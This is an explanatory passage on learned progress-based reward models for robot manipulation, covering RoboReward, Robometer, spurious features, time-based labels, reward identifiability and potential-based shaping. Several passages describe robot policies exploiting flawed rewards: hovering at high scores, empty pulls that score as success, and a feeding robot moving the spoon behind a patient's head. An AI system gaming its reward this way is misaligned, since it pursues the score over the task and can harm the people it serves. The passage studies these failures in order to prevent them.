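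One way to create a failure example is to keep the video and change the instruction. In the researchers' example, a robot puts a pepper into a pot on a stove. If the instruction were to put the pepper on the shelf, the same video would deserve partial credit, since the robot did move the pepper. If the instruction were to clean the pot, it would deserve none. To write these instructions, GPT-5 mini first describes the video from one frame per second and plans a different shortcoming for each score from 1 to 4. A small Qwen model then writes one instruction for each score, and GPT-5 mini checks the set against the scale. Sets that fail the check are rewritten.

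Changing a video's instruction could produce training examples of the distinction that the three-drawer task requires. A video of the middle drawer opening, paired with "open the upper drawer", is a wrong-object failure with a score of 1. However, the planning model generates the alternative instructions and may produce more obvious mismatches, so such a pair is not guaranteed.

The other way is to keep the instruction and cut the video short, which Lee and colleagues do at several points in each successful recording. GPT-5 mini then checks the score assigned to each clip. A clip that stops as the gripper reaches the handle, for example, shows a task barely begun. Both techniques start from competent behaviour, so they cannot produce examples of a gripper slipping or a robot knocking something over. To cover such failures, the researchers added RoboArena, a set of real attempts by various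 robot policies that human evaluators had scored from 0 to 100.

Lee and colleagues used the resulting 45,072 examples to train versions of Qwen3-VL with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The manufactured failures were essential. When the researchers left them out and trained the smaller model only on RoboArena and the untouched successes, its average error on their benchmark was 1.45 points, compared with 1.03 before they trained it. Adding the failures made by changing instructions reduced the error to 1.08, and adding the clips as well reduced it to 0.85. The choice of training data made almost no difference on RoboArena's own attempts, so a laboratory that tested only on those would have missed the problem.

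### How leading models did on the benchmark

RoboRewardBench, the accompanying benchmark, contains 2,831 examples from 14 types of robot, with tasks that do not occur in the training set. A person checked every example and discarded those with an unjustified score. Lee and colleagues tested 22 VLMs and report each model's mean absolute error, which is the average distance between its scores and the correct ones. For comparison, if all five scores were equally common, a model that always answered 3 would have an error of 1.2.

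| Model | Rank | Error over all sources | Error on RoboArena |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoboReward 8B | 1 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| RoboReward 4B | 4 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 5 | 0.85 | 1.23 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 7 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 11 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 22 | 1.61 | 1.44 |

GPT-5 mini came second, but the benchmark may be biased towards its judgements. It planned and checked the manufactured examples, and the people who verified the test set could read its reasons for accepting each score. However, it also beat the larger GPT-5 on RoboArena, where people had supplied the scores, so such bias probably doesn't fully explain its result.

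Newer models did not always score better. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, ranked sixth, while GPT-5, from August 2025, ranked third. Errors also varied widely between data sources, which the averages don't show. Gemini 3 Pro had an error of 0.40 on one laboratory's recordings and 1.49 on another's. RoboReward 8B, which ranked first overall, had an error of 1.39 on recordings of a two-armed robot handling towels.

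Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 is a Google DeepMind model trained on robot data and intended for tasks such as estimating progress, but it made basic mistakes on individual videos. It gave 5 out of 5 to a video in which the robot missed the handle of a drawer, which stayed shut, and 2 to another in which the robot opened the drawer. When Lee and colleagues prompted it to describe the first video, it correctly identified the box, the handle and the label on a can of green beans, but it said that the gripper closed around the handle and dragged the box.

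The difference also appeared in trial-and-error training on a real robot arm. A policy that opened a drawer in 10% of attempts improved to 45% with rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER, 80% with RoboReward 8B and 90% with a human judge. The gap between RoboReward and the human judge was wider on moving a toy monkey to a towel, where the policy reached 50% with RoboReward and 75% with the human judge.

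### Robometer: scores and comparisons together

RoboReward rates an attempt only after it ends, whereas Robometer, a model from Liang and colleagues, scores progress at every frame. Liang and colleagues also trained it on far more data. Their dataset, RBM-1M, contains 1,059,370 video-instruction pairs from 21 kinds of robot and from people. About 80% come from demonstration collections, including the whole RoboReward training set. Another 13% come from collections that mix successes with failures, and nearly three quarters of those are simulated. Most of the rest show people, either working alone in their kitchens or repeating a robot's tasks.

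Frames in a successful video can be labelled with progress according to elapsed time, but no simple rule gives the progress at each moment of an attempt that stalls, recovers and then drops the object. Liang and colleagues reasoned that it is much easier to decide which of two attempts is better, so their model learns from comparisons as well as from progress labels.

Robometer builds on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model. In training, the input is an instruction and two videos of eight frames each. An extra marker called a progress token follows each frame of the first video. The network's output at that marker depends only on the instruction and the frames up to that point, so later frames cannot affect the score. A preference token follows the second video, and the output there can depend on both videos. Small additional networks turn the outputs at these tokens into a progress score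 and a probability of success for each frame, and a preference between the videos. After training, the progress score requires only one video.

Training minimises the sum of three losses, or measures of error:

L = L_progress + L_success + L_preference.

For a successful recording, the progress label for frame t of T is t/T, so the six-frame drawer video gets labels of 0.17, 0.33, 0.5, 0.67, 0.83 and 1. Like TimeRewarder, Robometer predicts a probability for each of several bins and splits the target between the two nearest. Robometer uses ten bins covering 0 to 1. The loss at each frame is −Σ yᵢ log pᵢ, where yᵢ is the target weight on bin i and pᵢ is the predicted probability. The researchers average this loss over the eight frames.

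The success target is 1 once the task is complete and 0 while it clearly is not. Frames just before completion are often ambiguous, so Liang and colleagues leave them out.

The *preference* loss is −log q, where q is the probability that the model gives to the better video. It is 0.11 when q is 0.9 and rises to 2.30 when q is 0.1. Rank2Reward also learned from comparisons, but it scored each frame separately and then compared the scores. Robometer compares the two videos directly, which ranked attempts more accurately in the researchers' tests.

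The comparison and the progress score are separate outputs of one network, and only the score serves as the dense reward. Training the model to prefer a success to a failure changes the shared network and so may improve the score, but nothing in the losses forces the failure's score down. The model can therefore choose the right video in a pair and still give the failed one a high score when judging it alone.

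### Three ways to build a comparison

No one had to compare videos by hand for this purpose. Liang and colleagues construct the pairs automatically, by three methods.

*Better against worse attempts.* Both videos show attempts at the same instruction. Either one succeeded and the other failed, or people scored one higher for partial completion. These pairs include real accidents, which are missing from edited videos of successful attempts. The failed video generally has no progress labels, so it influences the score only through the preference loss. The paper's appendix is inconsistent about whether RoboArena's human scores are an exception.

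*Mismatched instructions.* The two videos show different tasks, and the model receives the instruction for one of them. The video that matches the instruction counts as the better one, and every frame of the other has a progress label of 0. In half of these pairs, both videos come from the same source, to keep the model from identifying the matching video by how the laboratory looks.

This is a cruder version of RoboReward's changed instructions. RoboReward's scale would give partial credit to a robot that moved the right pepper to the wrong place, whereas Robometer's label would be 0. Random pairing also rarely produces two videos that differ only in which drawer moved. A model can usually tell "fold the towel" from "open the drawer" by the type of movement, without checking which object the instruction names. This may partly explain why Robometer still favoured the middle drawer in the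 test by Luo and colleagues when the instruction named the upper one.

*Rewound video.* Both sides of the comparison come from a single successful recording, a technique that Liang and colleagues took from an earlier reward model called ReWiND. The better side runs forwards. The worse side runs forwards and then partly back, or backwards throughout, and its progress labels fall as the frames reverse. With the drawer video, the better side might be frames 2 to 6, and the worse side frames 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 5, 4. The worse side's labels would then climb from 0.33 to 1 and drop to 0.67. Like TimeRewarder's backward pairs, this teaches the model to treat a drawer sliding shut as lost progress.

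Scale alone does not account for Robometer's results. An enlarged version of ReWiND's network, which does not start from a pretrained VLM, ranked failed, partial and successful attempts no better than chance after training on the same million recordings.

### What the training needs besides video

RoboReward and Robometer are action-free in the sense that neither learns from recorded actions, but they require more than the simpler methods in other ways.

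| Source of training signal | Language labels | Recorded failures | Judgement added to the video |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robometer: progress and success labels | Only as input | No | Which attempts succeeded, and when the task was complete |
| Robometer: rewound video | Only as input | No | That the original attempt succeeded |
| Robometer: mismatched instructions | Yes, they decide the label | No | A correct description of each task |
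| Robometer: better against worse | Yes, to match the attempts | Yes | The outcome of each attempt |
| RoboReward: clipped video | Yes, to check the score | No | A score checked by GPT-5 mini |
| RoboReward: changed instructions | Yes, old and new | No | Instructions and scores from GPT-5 mini and Qwen |
| RoboReward: RoboArena attempts | Yes | Yes | Progress scores from people |

Rewinding comes closest to needing video alone. The order of the frames supplies the labels, and the instruction only identifies the task. Even the t/T labels depend on some human judgment, because operators often keep recording after the robot has finished. Liang and colleagues watched ten recordings from each source, marked the frame where the task was complete, and set a single cut-off for the whole source, usually at 80% to 95% of the recording's length. This took about two minutes per source. The cut-off corrects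 for the typical delay but not for variation between recordings.

When a model judges the attempts, its mistakes can pass into the training data. Robometer takes some of its examples of failure from SOAR, a dataset of attempts that a robot made by itself and a VLM then labelled as successes or failures. Many of the labels were wrong, and some of the tasks were impossible or already complete in the first frame. Liang and colleagues used another VLM to clean the dataset, removing 45% of it. Zhang and colleagues point out that occasional human checks on automatic labels can still miss systematic errors.

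Ordinary human video plays a smaller part than the size of RBM-1M might suggest. Most of it comes from Epic-Kitchens, which also supplied the drawer clips for Chang and colleagues. Liang and colleagues found the collection's descriptions and end times too unreliable for progress labels, so they use its 37,030 clips only in comparisons. The human videos with progress labels come from collections that pair them with robot videos of the same tasks.

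## What demonstration videos leave undetermined

Suppose that every video of a drawer-opening task shows two changes at once: the drawer slides out and the robot's arm pulls back. Let f₁ be how far the drawer has opened and f₂ how far the arm has pulled back, each as a fraction from 0 to 1. If the two fractions are equal in every frame, the score

w·f₁ + (1 − w)·f₂

has the same value for every w between 0 and 1. With w = 1 it measures the drawer and with w = 0 it measures only the arm, yet both versions match every progress label exactly. Testing on more successful videos would not separate them. They differ only on images that the videos lack, such as an arm that has pulled back from a drawer that is still shut. That image has f₁ = 0 and f₂ = 1, so it earns 1 − w.

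The labels do not constrain w, so its value depends on the network and the training method. Suppose a linear model has two weights that start at zero, and the arm's signal is three times as strong as the drawer's because the arm is larger in the picture. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error, so the arm's weight grows three times as fast. Since the arm's signal is also three times as strong, the arm contributes nine times as much to the score as the drawer. So w is 0.1, and an empty pull earns 0.9 out of 1.

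A single failed attempt would determine w. If the gripper slips off the handle, so that the arm pulls back alone, and the last frame is labeled 0, then 1 − w must be 0. A thousand more successes would still leave w undetermined. Real videos contain far more than two features, though, and each irrelevant one needs some recording in which it does not track progress on the task.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls a learned reward's dependence on such accidental correlations "reward confusion". It compares this to a known failure in the video game CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right during training and agents learn to run right instead of getting the coin. A reward learned from video can itself contain the mistake, whereas in CoinRun the reward was correct and the policy learned the wrong goal.

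### What else rises in a successful video

Several things besides task progress increase over almost any successful recording. For each one, the table gives a rollout with the three-drawer cabinet that would expose it.

| What the score may track | Rollout that would expose it | Correct response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elapsed time | The robot stops for ten seconds halfway through | No change during the stop |
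| Robot motion | The gripper makes the whole pulling movement beside the handle | A score near 0 |
| Change in the scene | The drawers stay shut, but the arm knocks a box off the cabinet | A score near 0 |
| The kind of action, whatever the object | The upper drawer opens instead of the middle one | A score near 0 |
| Completion, whatever the damage | The middle drawer opens and the cabinet tips over | A lower score than a clean success |

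Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, built tests of this sort from 1,117 videos of real robots running learned policies. Ordinary recordings contain few suitable cases, so the researchers selected these cases and paired them with attempts that deserved more credit. To test whether models reward robot motion itself, they used attempts in which a robot wiped with an empty gripper or pressed a switch that did not flip. In other failed attempts, the robot used the wrong object, went to the wrong destination or skipped a step.

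The researchers then checked how often a failed attempt scored at least as high as the median completed attempt at the same task. Few failed attempts scored that high with Robometer, the newer reward model Flora-Rewarder, or OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-6.1 Sol. At least half did with the reward models TOPReward, VLAC-8B and VLAC-Cut. Even the three strongest general-purpose VLMs could mistake motion for progress when comparing two frames from one video. They reported progress more often when the robot had completed an action that didn't advance the task than when nothing had happened.

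Zhang and colleagues describe tests of whether a score only follows change in the scene. The tests keep the video and change the instruction, so a score that tracks only scene change, motion or elapsed time would stay the same. TOPReward's scores fell sharply when its developers paired successful videos with unrelated instructions, so it passes a loose version of this test.

A scene can change a lot while a robot loses progress. In one recording used by Liang, Lin and colleagues, a robot told to put some books back knocked the whole shelf over, which reduced its true progress to zero. Of the nine models whose scores the researchers plotted, five lowered their scores when the shelf fell, but two ended with higher scores than before. A score based on how much the picture had changed would also have risen, but one recording cannot establish what those two models were tracking.

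Testing whether a score ignores the named object requires instructions that differ only in the object. In a test by Luo and colleagues, Robometer did not follow such a change, from "middle" to "upper" drawer. A wrong placement also looks like progress to a model that does not check the destination against the instruction. Liang, Lin and colleagues found that general-purpose VLMs often registered a loss of progress when a robot dropped something, but when it put an object in the wrong place, they reported a loss barely more often than at any other moment. Robometer was among the most responsive of the specialised models, but none caught more than half of these misplacements.

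Damage is harder still, because most instructions don't mention it. "Open the middle drawer" doesn't mention the glass on top of the cabinet, and RoboReward's five-point scale covers only the task's requirements. In the three-drawer experiment, a robot that opened both the middle and the upper drawer still counted as successful, so Luo and colleagues also recorded how often the upper drawer moved, whether or not the attempt succeeded. Liang, Lin and colleagues report that Tian, Wu and Bajcsy found the same kind of problem on a real robot, where learned reward models scored unsafe behaviour too highly even though human evaluators rejected it. A paired test needs two successful rollouts, only one of which causes damage. If the damage comes from excessive force and leaves no visible trace, even that pair won't help a model that receives only images.

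### What time labels do to pauses, speed and retries

Unlike the other substitutes, elapsed time is often the training label itself. The example below uses invented timings for three successful videos of a drawer, and labels each frame with the fraction of the video that has passed.

| State | Steady, 10 s | Ten-second pause at the handle, 20 s | Slip and second try, 16 s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
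| Handle gripped, drawer shut | 0.40 | 0.20, rising to 0.70 during the pause | 0.25, then 0.63 on the second grip |
| Drawer half open | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.44, then 0.81 |
| Drawer fully open | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The labels for the same grip on the same shut drawer range from 0.20 to 0.70. In the third video, the drawer has a higher label when it is shut on the second try than when it is half open on the first, so a model that matched these labels would treat the slip as progress. If an operator worked at half speed throughout, the label of each state would stay the same, but the credit for each second of work would be halved.

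Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *UR-VC*, put this in a formula. If the label at time t in a video of length T is t/T, then over any interval H the label rises by

(t + H)/T − t/T = H/T,

which contains nothing about what the robot did. Every second of the 20-second video earns 0.05, whether the robot is pulling, waiting or letting the drawer slide shut. Zhao and colleagues also warn that a model trained on such labels may explain the differences between videos by incidental cues, such as texture or the operator's speed.

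A network trained on many videos averages over them, which removes some of this distortion when operators pause at different stages. Averaging doesn't help if every operator slows down at the handle, because the labels then share the same distortion. Zhang and colleagues note that real progress is often uneven in this way, with long plateaus during searching or careful alignment and a sudden jump when a subgoal is complete.

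To estimate how often time labels hide a setback, Zhao and colleagues analysed 150 recordings of a two-armed robot flattening and folding clothes. For each frame, they found similar-looking frames in other recordings and used the average of their time labels as a corrected label. If a garment wrinkles again late in one recording, it resembles garments seen earlier in other recordings, so its corrected label drops. For 13.4% of frames, the corrected label fell noticeably over about the next 1.7 seconds, while the original label always rose. This figure is an estimate because nobody had recorded the cloth's true progress. It may also be higher than it would be for rigid objects such as drawers, since cloth slips and wrinkles more.

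### The same view at two stages

A single image can also leave progress ambiguous, even if every robot works at a constant pace. In the drawer example from Liu and colleagues, the hand near the drawer looks the same when it is four steps from the goal as when it is one step away, so a model given single images learns to predict the average, 2.5 steps.

This average distorts the rewards more than it distorts the distances. The six images in the video are 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 steps from the goal, but the model learns distances of 5, 2.5, 3, 2, 2.5 and 0. If the reward for each step is the reduction in distance, the five steps earn 2.5, −0.5, 1, −0.5 and 2.5 instead of 1 each. Reaching for the drawer earns half of the total reward, and the next step, opening it, is penalized. An agent trained on these rewards has a reason to stop with its hand by the drawer.

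Adding recent frames, as Liu and colleagues suggest, resolves the ambiguity in this example, because the hand arrives from its starting position the first time and from the open drawer the second time. But Zhang and colleagues describe a robot that must pick and place several objects. Its first and second picks look nearly identical, and a short window of frames may not show how many objects are already in place.

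Robometer and TimeRewarder predict a probability for each level of progress, which helps only if the model doesn't then average the levels. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* that a model may correctly put half its probability on each of two possible stages, and the average will match neither. Their model, REMORA, keeps a memory of earlier frames and selects the likely level nearest to its previous estimate.

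But memory also gives a model a way to measure elapsed time. *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* (Zhang and An, 2026) demonstrated this problem in a robot policy trained by imitation, which stored 32 frames evenly spaced over the attempt so far. In simulation, the robot had to pick up and place a cube a given number of times and then press a button. It succeeded in 47 of 50 attempts. When it was made to stand still twice for five seconds, it succeeded in only 16, usually failing because it pressed the button too early. When the pauses were just as long but left no frames in its memory, its success rate was almost back to normal.

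The researchers then removed the pauses and changed only the time stamps on the stored frames. With a clock running 1.5 times too fast, success fell to 18 of 50 attempts, and the robot pressed too early in every failure. With a clock at half speed, it made extra repetitions. Removing the time stamps did not solve the problem either, because frames from a pause still filled the memory. A version trained without time stamps succeeded in 21 of 50 attempts with pauses.

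Zhang and An tested policies, not reward models, but both of their interventions would work on a reward model that takes several frames. *RynnValue* (2026), which introduces a model that estimates the time left in a task, describes the same shortcut in reward models of this kind. When the input frames are evenly spaced and in order, a network can produce a standard curve from each frame's position. The curves look smooth but don't reflect failures or lost progress. To prevent this, the developers vary the gaps between frames and shuffle the order in half of the training sequences.

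Widely used reward models also appear to rely on elapsed time. Liang, Lin and colleagues tested reward models on attempts in which the robot lost progress or never finished. For nearly two thirds of the models, the scores followed elapsed time more closely than the true state of the task on most of these attempts.

### When time is a good label

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Progress-Guided Diffusion Policy for Vision-Language Robotic Manipulation*, argue that time labels are justified because their expert demonstrations are "curated to advance steadily toward completion". In such recordings, the share of time elapsed is close to the share of the task completed, and it takes almost no computation. They trained a progress model on these labels and used it to steer a policy's choice of actions in a simulated benchmark. The average number of steps to finish a task fell from 90.4 to 77.3,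 and the success rate rose from 92.7% to 93.6%.

How steady real demonstrations are depends on the task and on who is in control. Wang and colleagues marked every mistake in two sets of successful real recordings. In 1,953 demonstrations of parcel handling by human operators, mistakes took up 461 frames, compared with about 584,000 frames of labelled work (less than 0.1%). In recordings of a robot scanning and storing medicine bottles, they took up 22,002 frames, compared with about 699,000 (3%). A fifth of the bottle recordings came from a policy working by itself, with a person stepping in to correct it. The assumption that progress never reverses therefore nearly always holds for skilled operators on a simple job, but is less reliable once a policy takes over. These counts cover mistakes such as empty grasps and dropped objects, so they don't show whether the work advanced at an even pace.

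Steadier demonstrations make time labels more accurate, but they also make it harder to tell whether a model has learned to recognise progress in the task or only the passage of time. Zhang and An could predict how many repetitions a demonstration had completed from time alone, with 89% accuracy on the cube task and 80% on a similar one. Yan and colleagues' progress model differed from its labels by only 0.07 on average, but those labels were based on time, so either kind of model would produce a small error.

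The defence applies to the demonstrations, but a reward model has to score whatever the policy does. Yan and colleagues later train their progress model further on the policy's own successful rollouts, which they say include recoveries and near-failures. On these rollouts, they penalise the model whenever it predicts clearly less progress at a later moment than at an earlier one. If the robot drops the object, picks it up again and succeeds, the true progress falls at the drop, but the penalty trains the model not to predict that fall. Time labels are therefore safest when people have removed the hesitant and faulty recordings and the model will only score behaviour close to what remains.

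### What mathematics says about the ambiguity

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much of a reward function different kinds of data can reveal. A reward is partially identifiable if several different rewards would produce the same data. They assume an environment with finitely many states, all fully visible, and unlimited recordings, including actions, of an expert who behaves as the learning method expects. Under these conditions, any remaining ambiguity comes from the type of data, not a shortage of it.

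According to one of their theorems, recordings of an optimal expert show which actions are best in the states the expert visits. In states the expert never visits, the reward is "effectively unconstrained", except that moving into such a state must not become better than what the expert did.

Suppose the expert, standing at the handle, expects a return of 1 from opening the drawer, and the discount factor is 0.9. A reward function that fits the recordings may give 1 per step forever for sitting with the arm pulled back and the drawer shut. The return from sitting there is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 once the robot is in that state, or 9 as seen from the handle. To keep the expert's choice optimal, the reward function must also penalize entering that state by more than 8.

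Because of this penalty, the ambiguity is often harmless. Skalse and colleagues show that most kinds of data are sufficient if the new policy is optimal for the learned reward and acts in the same environment, since every reward that fits the data then leads to behaviour that is also optimal for the true reward. A progress score trained on time labels has the same ambiguity about unvisited states but lacks this guarantee. Its training fits numbers to the video frames without requiring the demonstrator's behaviour to be the best available, so the score need not include a penalty for entering a state that it rates too highly.

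Skalse and colleagues prove that anything computed from a source of data leaves the reward at least as ambiguous as the source does. A video is a recording of states and actions with the actions removed and the states reduced to pictures, so it cannot reveal more about the reward than the full recording. Skalse and colleagues also prove that two sources together reveal more than either alone if each can distinguish some rewards that the other cannot. In their idealised setting, noisy comparisons between all possible attempts, including bad ones, determine the reward almost completely, but no real dataset comes near that coverage.

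A change of environment makes this ambiguity worse. Suppose a pull opens the drawer 80% of the time and slips otherwise. A reward of 1 for opening and 0 for slipping averages 0.8, and so does a reward of 0.75 for opening and 1 for slipping. Data that reveals only the value of each action cannot distinguish these rewards. On a robot that slips half the time, however, the averages become 0.5 and 0.875, so the second reward gives a higher average to the robot that slips more often. Skalse and colleagues prove that such data may place no useful constraint on the learned reward wherever the environment's behaviour changes.

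This freedom disappears when the reward depends only on the current state, so the theorem does not apply directly to a score for single images. But if the new environment contains very different states from the old one, as when a gripper replaces a human hand, the learned reward still depends mainly on how the learning method happens to generalise.

### Small errors and large losses

Real reward models make errors even on familiar images, and these errors can matter even when they are small on average. Luo and colleagues cite work by Fluri and colleagues, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, for the result that low prediction error need not imply low regret after optimisation. Regret is the difference in true return between the best possible policy and the policy that training produces.

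The two-feature score can have a tiny average error and still lead to a large regret. Suppose the score is correct for the last image of every attempt except empty pulls, which earn 0.9 instead of 0, and that one test image in 10,000 shows an empty pull. The average error is then 0.00009. If an empty pull takes 5 steps, opening the drawer takes 30, and the discount factor is 0.99, the empty pull is worth 0.99⁵ × 0.9, or about 0.86, and opening the drawer is worth 0.99³⁰, or about 0.74. The best policy for the learned score therefore never opens the drawer, and its regret is the full 0.74. The arithmetic is the same whether the model's input is an image, a sentence or a list of joint angles.

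Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, had earlier produced such failures in simulation. Their reward models were small neural networks that took numerical features, such as positions and joint speeds, instead of video, and learned from 52,326 comparisons between attempts. The researchers generated the comparisons from the true reward, so they could check both the learned reward and the resulting policy against it.

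| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The failed policies earned more of the learned reward than the successful ones did, so weak optimisation was not the cause. In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front, where the signed difference between their positions shrinks along with the distance between them, just as f₁ and f₂ rise together in the drawer videos. The reward model learned the signed difference, which keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head and even behind it.

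Another version of the feeding task shows how a reward can ignore damage. When Tien and colleagues removed information about the food from the reward model's input, the robot still brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and its success rate fell from 97.3% to 4%. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the information was needed to learn the reward but not to do the task. A reward model trained on video may similarly lack information it needs if the camera cannot show how hard a gripper squeezes.

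The success rates are weak evidence about present-day VLMs, which are far larger and start with broad knowledge of images, but the way the failures arose is still relevant. Tien and colleagues trained on failed attempts as well as successes. They added random actions to an expert's behaviour to produce attempts of widely varying quality, but few of those attempts took the spoon behind the head. Similarly, even a large collection of failed drawer videos would leave w undetermined if the arm never pulled back without the drawer.

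## Turning a progress score into a reward

A progress score describes one moment of a rollout, but training increases the total reward over the whole rollout, so it needs a rule for turning scores into rewards. Depending on the rule, the highest total for the same score can come from finishing the task, stopping just short of it or going round in circles, even if the score is always correct.

### Rewarding the level or the change

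One rule gives the agent the score itself as the reward at every step. Another uses the change in the score since the previous step. A third rewards increases and gives no reward for decreases. The table applies all three rules, without discounting, to invented rollouts that start from a score of 0.

| Rollout | Level | Increases only | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jumps to 0.9 and hovers there until step 100 | 90 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
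| Rises by 0.1 a step, finishes at step 10 and ends | 5.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Swings between 0.5 and 0.6 until step 100 | 55 | 5.5 | 0.6 |

Under the level rule, a robot that finishes in ten steps earns at most 10, because each step is worth at most 1 and the episode ends when it finishes. A robot that hovers earns 90. If the reward is instead the change in score, finishing earns more than hovering, 1 compared with 0.9.

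The last row shows why a drop in the progress score must lower the reward. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, recalls that early researchers found that an agent that wasn't penalized for leaving a rewarded area could collect more reward by repeatedly returning to it.

Rewarding change has a weakness too, which Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, describe. Write Φ(s) for the score in state s. With a discount factor γ, the changes over an endless rollout add up to

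−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …].

The first term is the same for every policy, and the rest is a scaled-down version of the level rule. Tan, Chen and colleagues conclude that the agent will settle in a high-scoring state instead of finishing, which they call a "semantic trap". That conclusion is too strong if the score is accurate and the last step is safe, because moving from 0.9 to 1 still adds to the total.

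Rewarding a robot according to a progress score can discourage it from finishing a task when the last step is risky. Suppose a robot holds a peg above a hole, with a score of 0.9. Pushing down either completes the task, which raises the score to 1, or knocks the peg out of reach, which lowers it to 0.3. An attempt therefore gains 0.1 or loses 0.6, so the robot gets more reward by not trying unless its chance of success is above 86%. If the only reward were 1 for completing the task, any chance of success would make trying worthwhile.

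### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to reward progress without this distortion. They start from a reward that already expresses the task, such as 1 for completion, and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for each step from state s to state s′. This is potential-based shaping, and Φ is the potential. Any function of the state will do, so a progress score is a natural candidate. The only difference from rewarding plain change is the γ in front of the new score.

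Over a rollout of n steps, the discounted sum of these extra rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

The sum telescopes, meaning that every score between the first and the last cancels because it appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, under the same discount. The agent cannot influence Φ(s₀), and γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks towards zero as the rollout gets longer. In an endless rollout, shaping therefore adds the same amount to every policy's return and doesn't change which policy is best.

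A robot gains nothing by making progress and then undoing it. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot opens a drawer, raising the score from 0.2 to 0.5, then lets it slide back to 0.2. The first step earns 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.25. The second earns 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.32, or −0.288 after discounting, so the robot loses 0.038 overall. It also gains nothing by waiting at a high score. At a score of 0.9, it loses 0.09 for each step it waits, and over an endless rollout these losses cancel whatever it earned by getting there.

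Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of added reward is safe in every environment, and traced some well-known failures of shaping to rewards that lacked this form. Skalse and colleagues later extended the result to all reward changes that preserve a given task's optimal policies.

The guarantee concerns which policies are best and doesn't ensure that training finds them. Although the guarantee is strong, most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler added rewards that lack it, according to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a simulated running humanoid.

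### When the episode ends

Rollouts on a real robot end, so the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) doesn't vanish, and its value depends on what the agent did. Grześ gives an example with two possible endings. The right one has a true reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the wrong one has a true reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. Ignoring terms common to both, the final step earns 100 + 10γ at the right ending and 1,000γ at the wrong one. For any γ above about 0.1, the shaped reward favours the wrong ending.

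The remedy is to set the potential to 0 in whatever state the episode ends, even if it ends because time ran out. The same state can keep its usual potential in rollouts that pass through it. An earlier proposal, also by Grześ, was to give no shaping reward for the final step, but this fails because the states just before the two endings can also differ in potential.

If a robot's progress score is hovering at 0.9 when time runs out, its reward for the last step is then γ × 0 − 0.9, so it loses all the credit it had built up. A robot that finishes the task also loses its credit but keeps the true reward for finishing.

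### Shaping with nothing to protect

An agent that learns from video often has no true reward. Suppose it receives only γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is the progress score. If Φ is set to 0 at the end of the rollout, or the rollout never ends, every policy earns a total discounted reward of exactly −Φ(s₀), so the reward does not favour any behaviour. If Φ keeps its value in the final state, the total is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), and the best policy reaches a high-scoring final state early.

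That is a reasonable aim as long as only completed tasks score high, but the formula does not correct a wrong Φ. With the faulty score that gave 0.9 for pulling the arm back from a shut drawer, a quick pull that leaves the drawer shut and ends the episode still earns more reward than opening it.

Tan, Adineera and Kim (2026) use shaping this way in *ProgAgent*. Given the first image of a rollout, the current image and an image of the goal, their model estimates how far along the current image is. This estimate serves as Φ, and the agent's only reward is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). They write that this form "guarantees policy invariance". The claim is true but empty here, because the task reward that shaping preserves is zero everywhere, so every policy is optimal for it. Any lasting preference between policies must come from the score at the end of the episode.

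ProgAgent learned three simulated tasks in sequence: pressing a button, opening a door and closing a window. Its success rates were 98.8%, 73.5% and 72.6%, compared with 43.1%, 54.8% and 61.7% for Rank2Reward. But ProgAgent also uses two techniques to avoid forgetting earlier tasks, which may explain as much of its lead over Rank2Reward as its reward does. On each task, the best competing method came within 0.7 percentage points of ProgAgent.

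Tan, Adineera and Kim address wrong scores differently, by also training the reward model on the policy's rollouts while the policy trains. This pulls the model's estimates for those rollouts towards zero, with high uncertainty. Without this step, success at closing the window fell substantially, which they attribute to false high scores on unfamiliar images. The correction treats good and bad rollouts alike, so as the agent improves, its successes also pull the estimates down, and only the expert videos pull them back up.

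### Changes that do not add up

Potential-based shaping requires one score for each state to make the rewards around a loop cancel. TimeRewarder, by Liu and colleagues, predicts the change between two frames directly, without scoring each state, so its predictions around a loop need not add up to zero.

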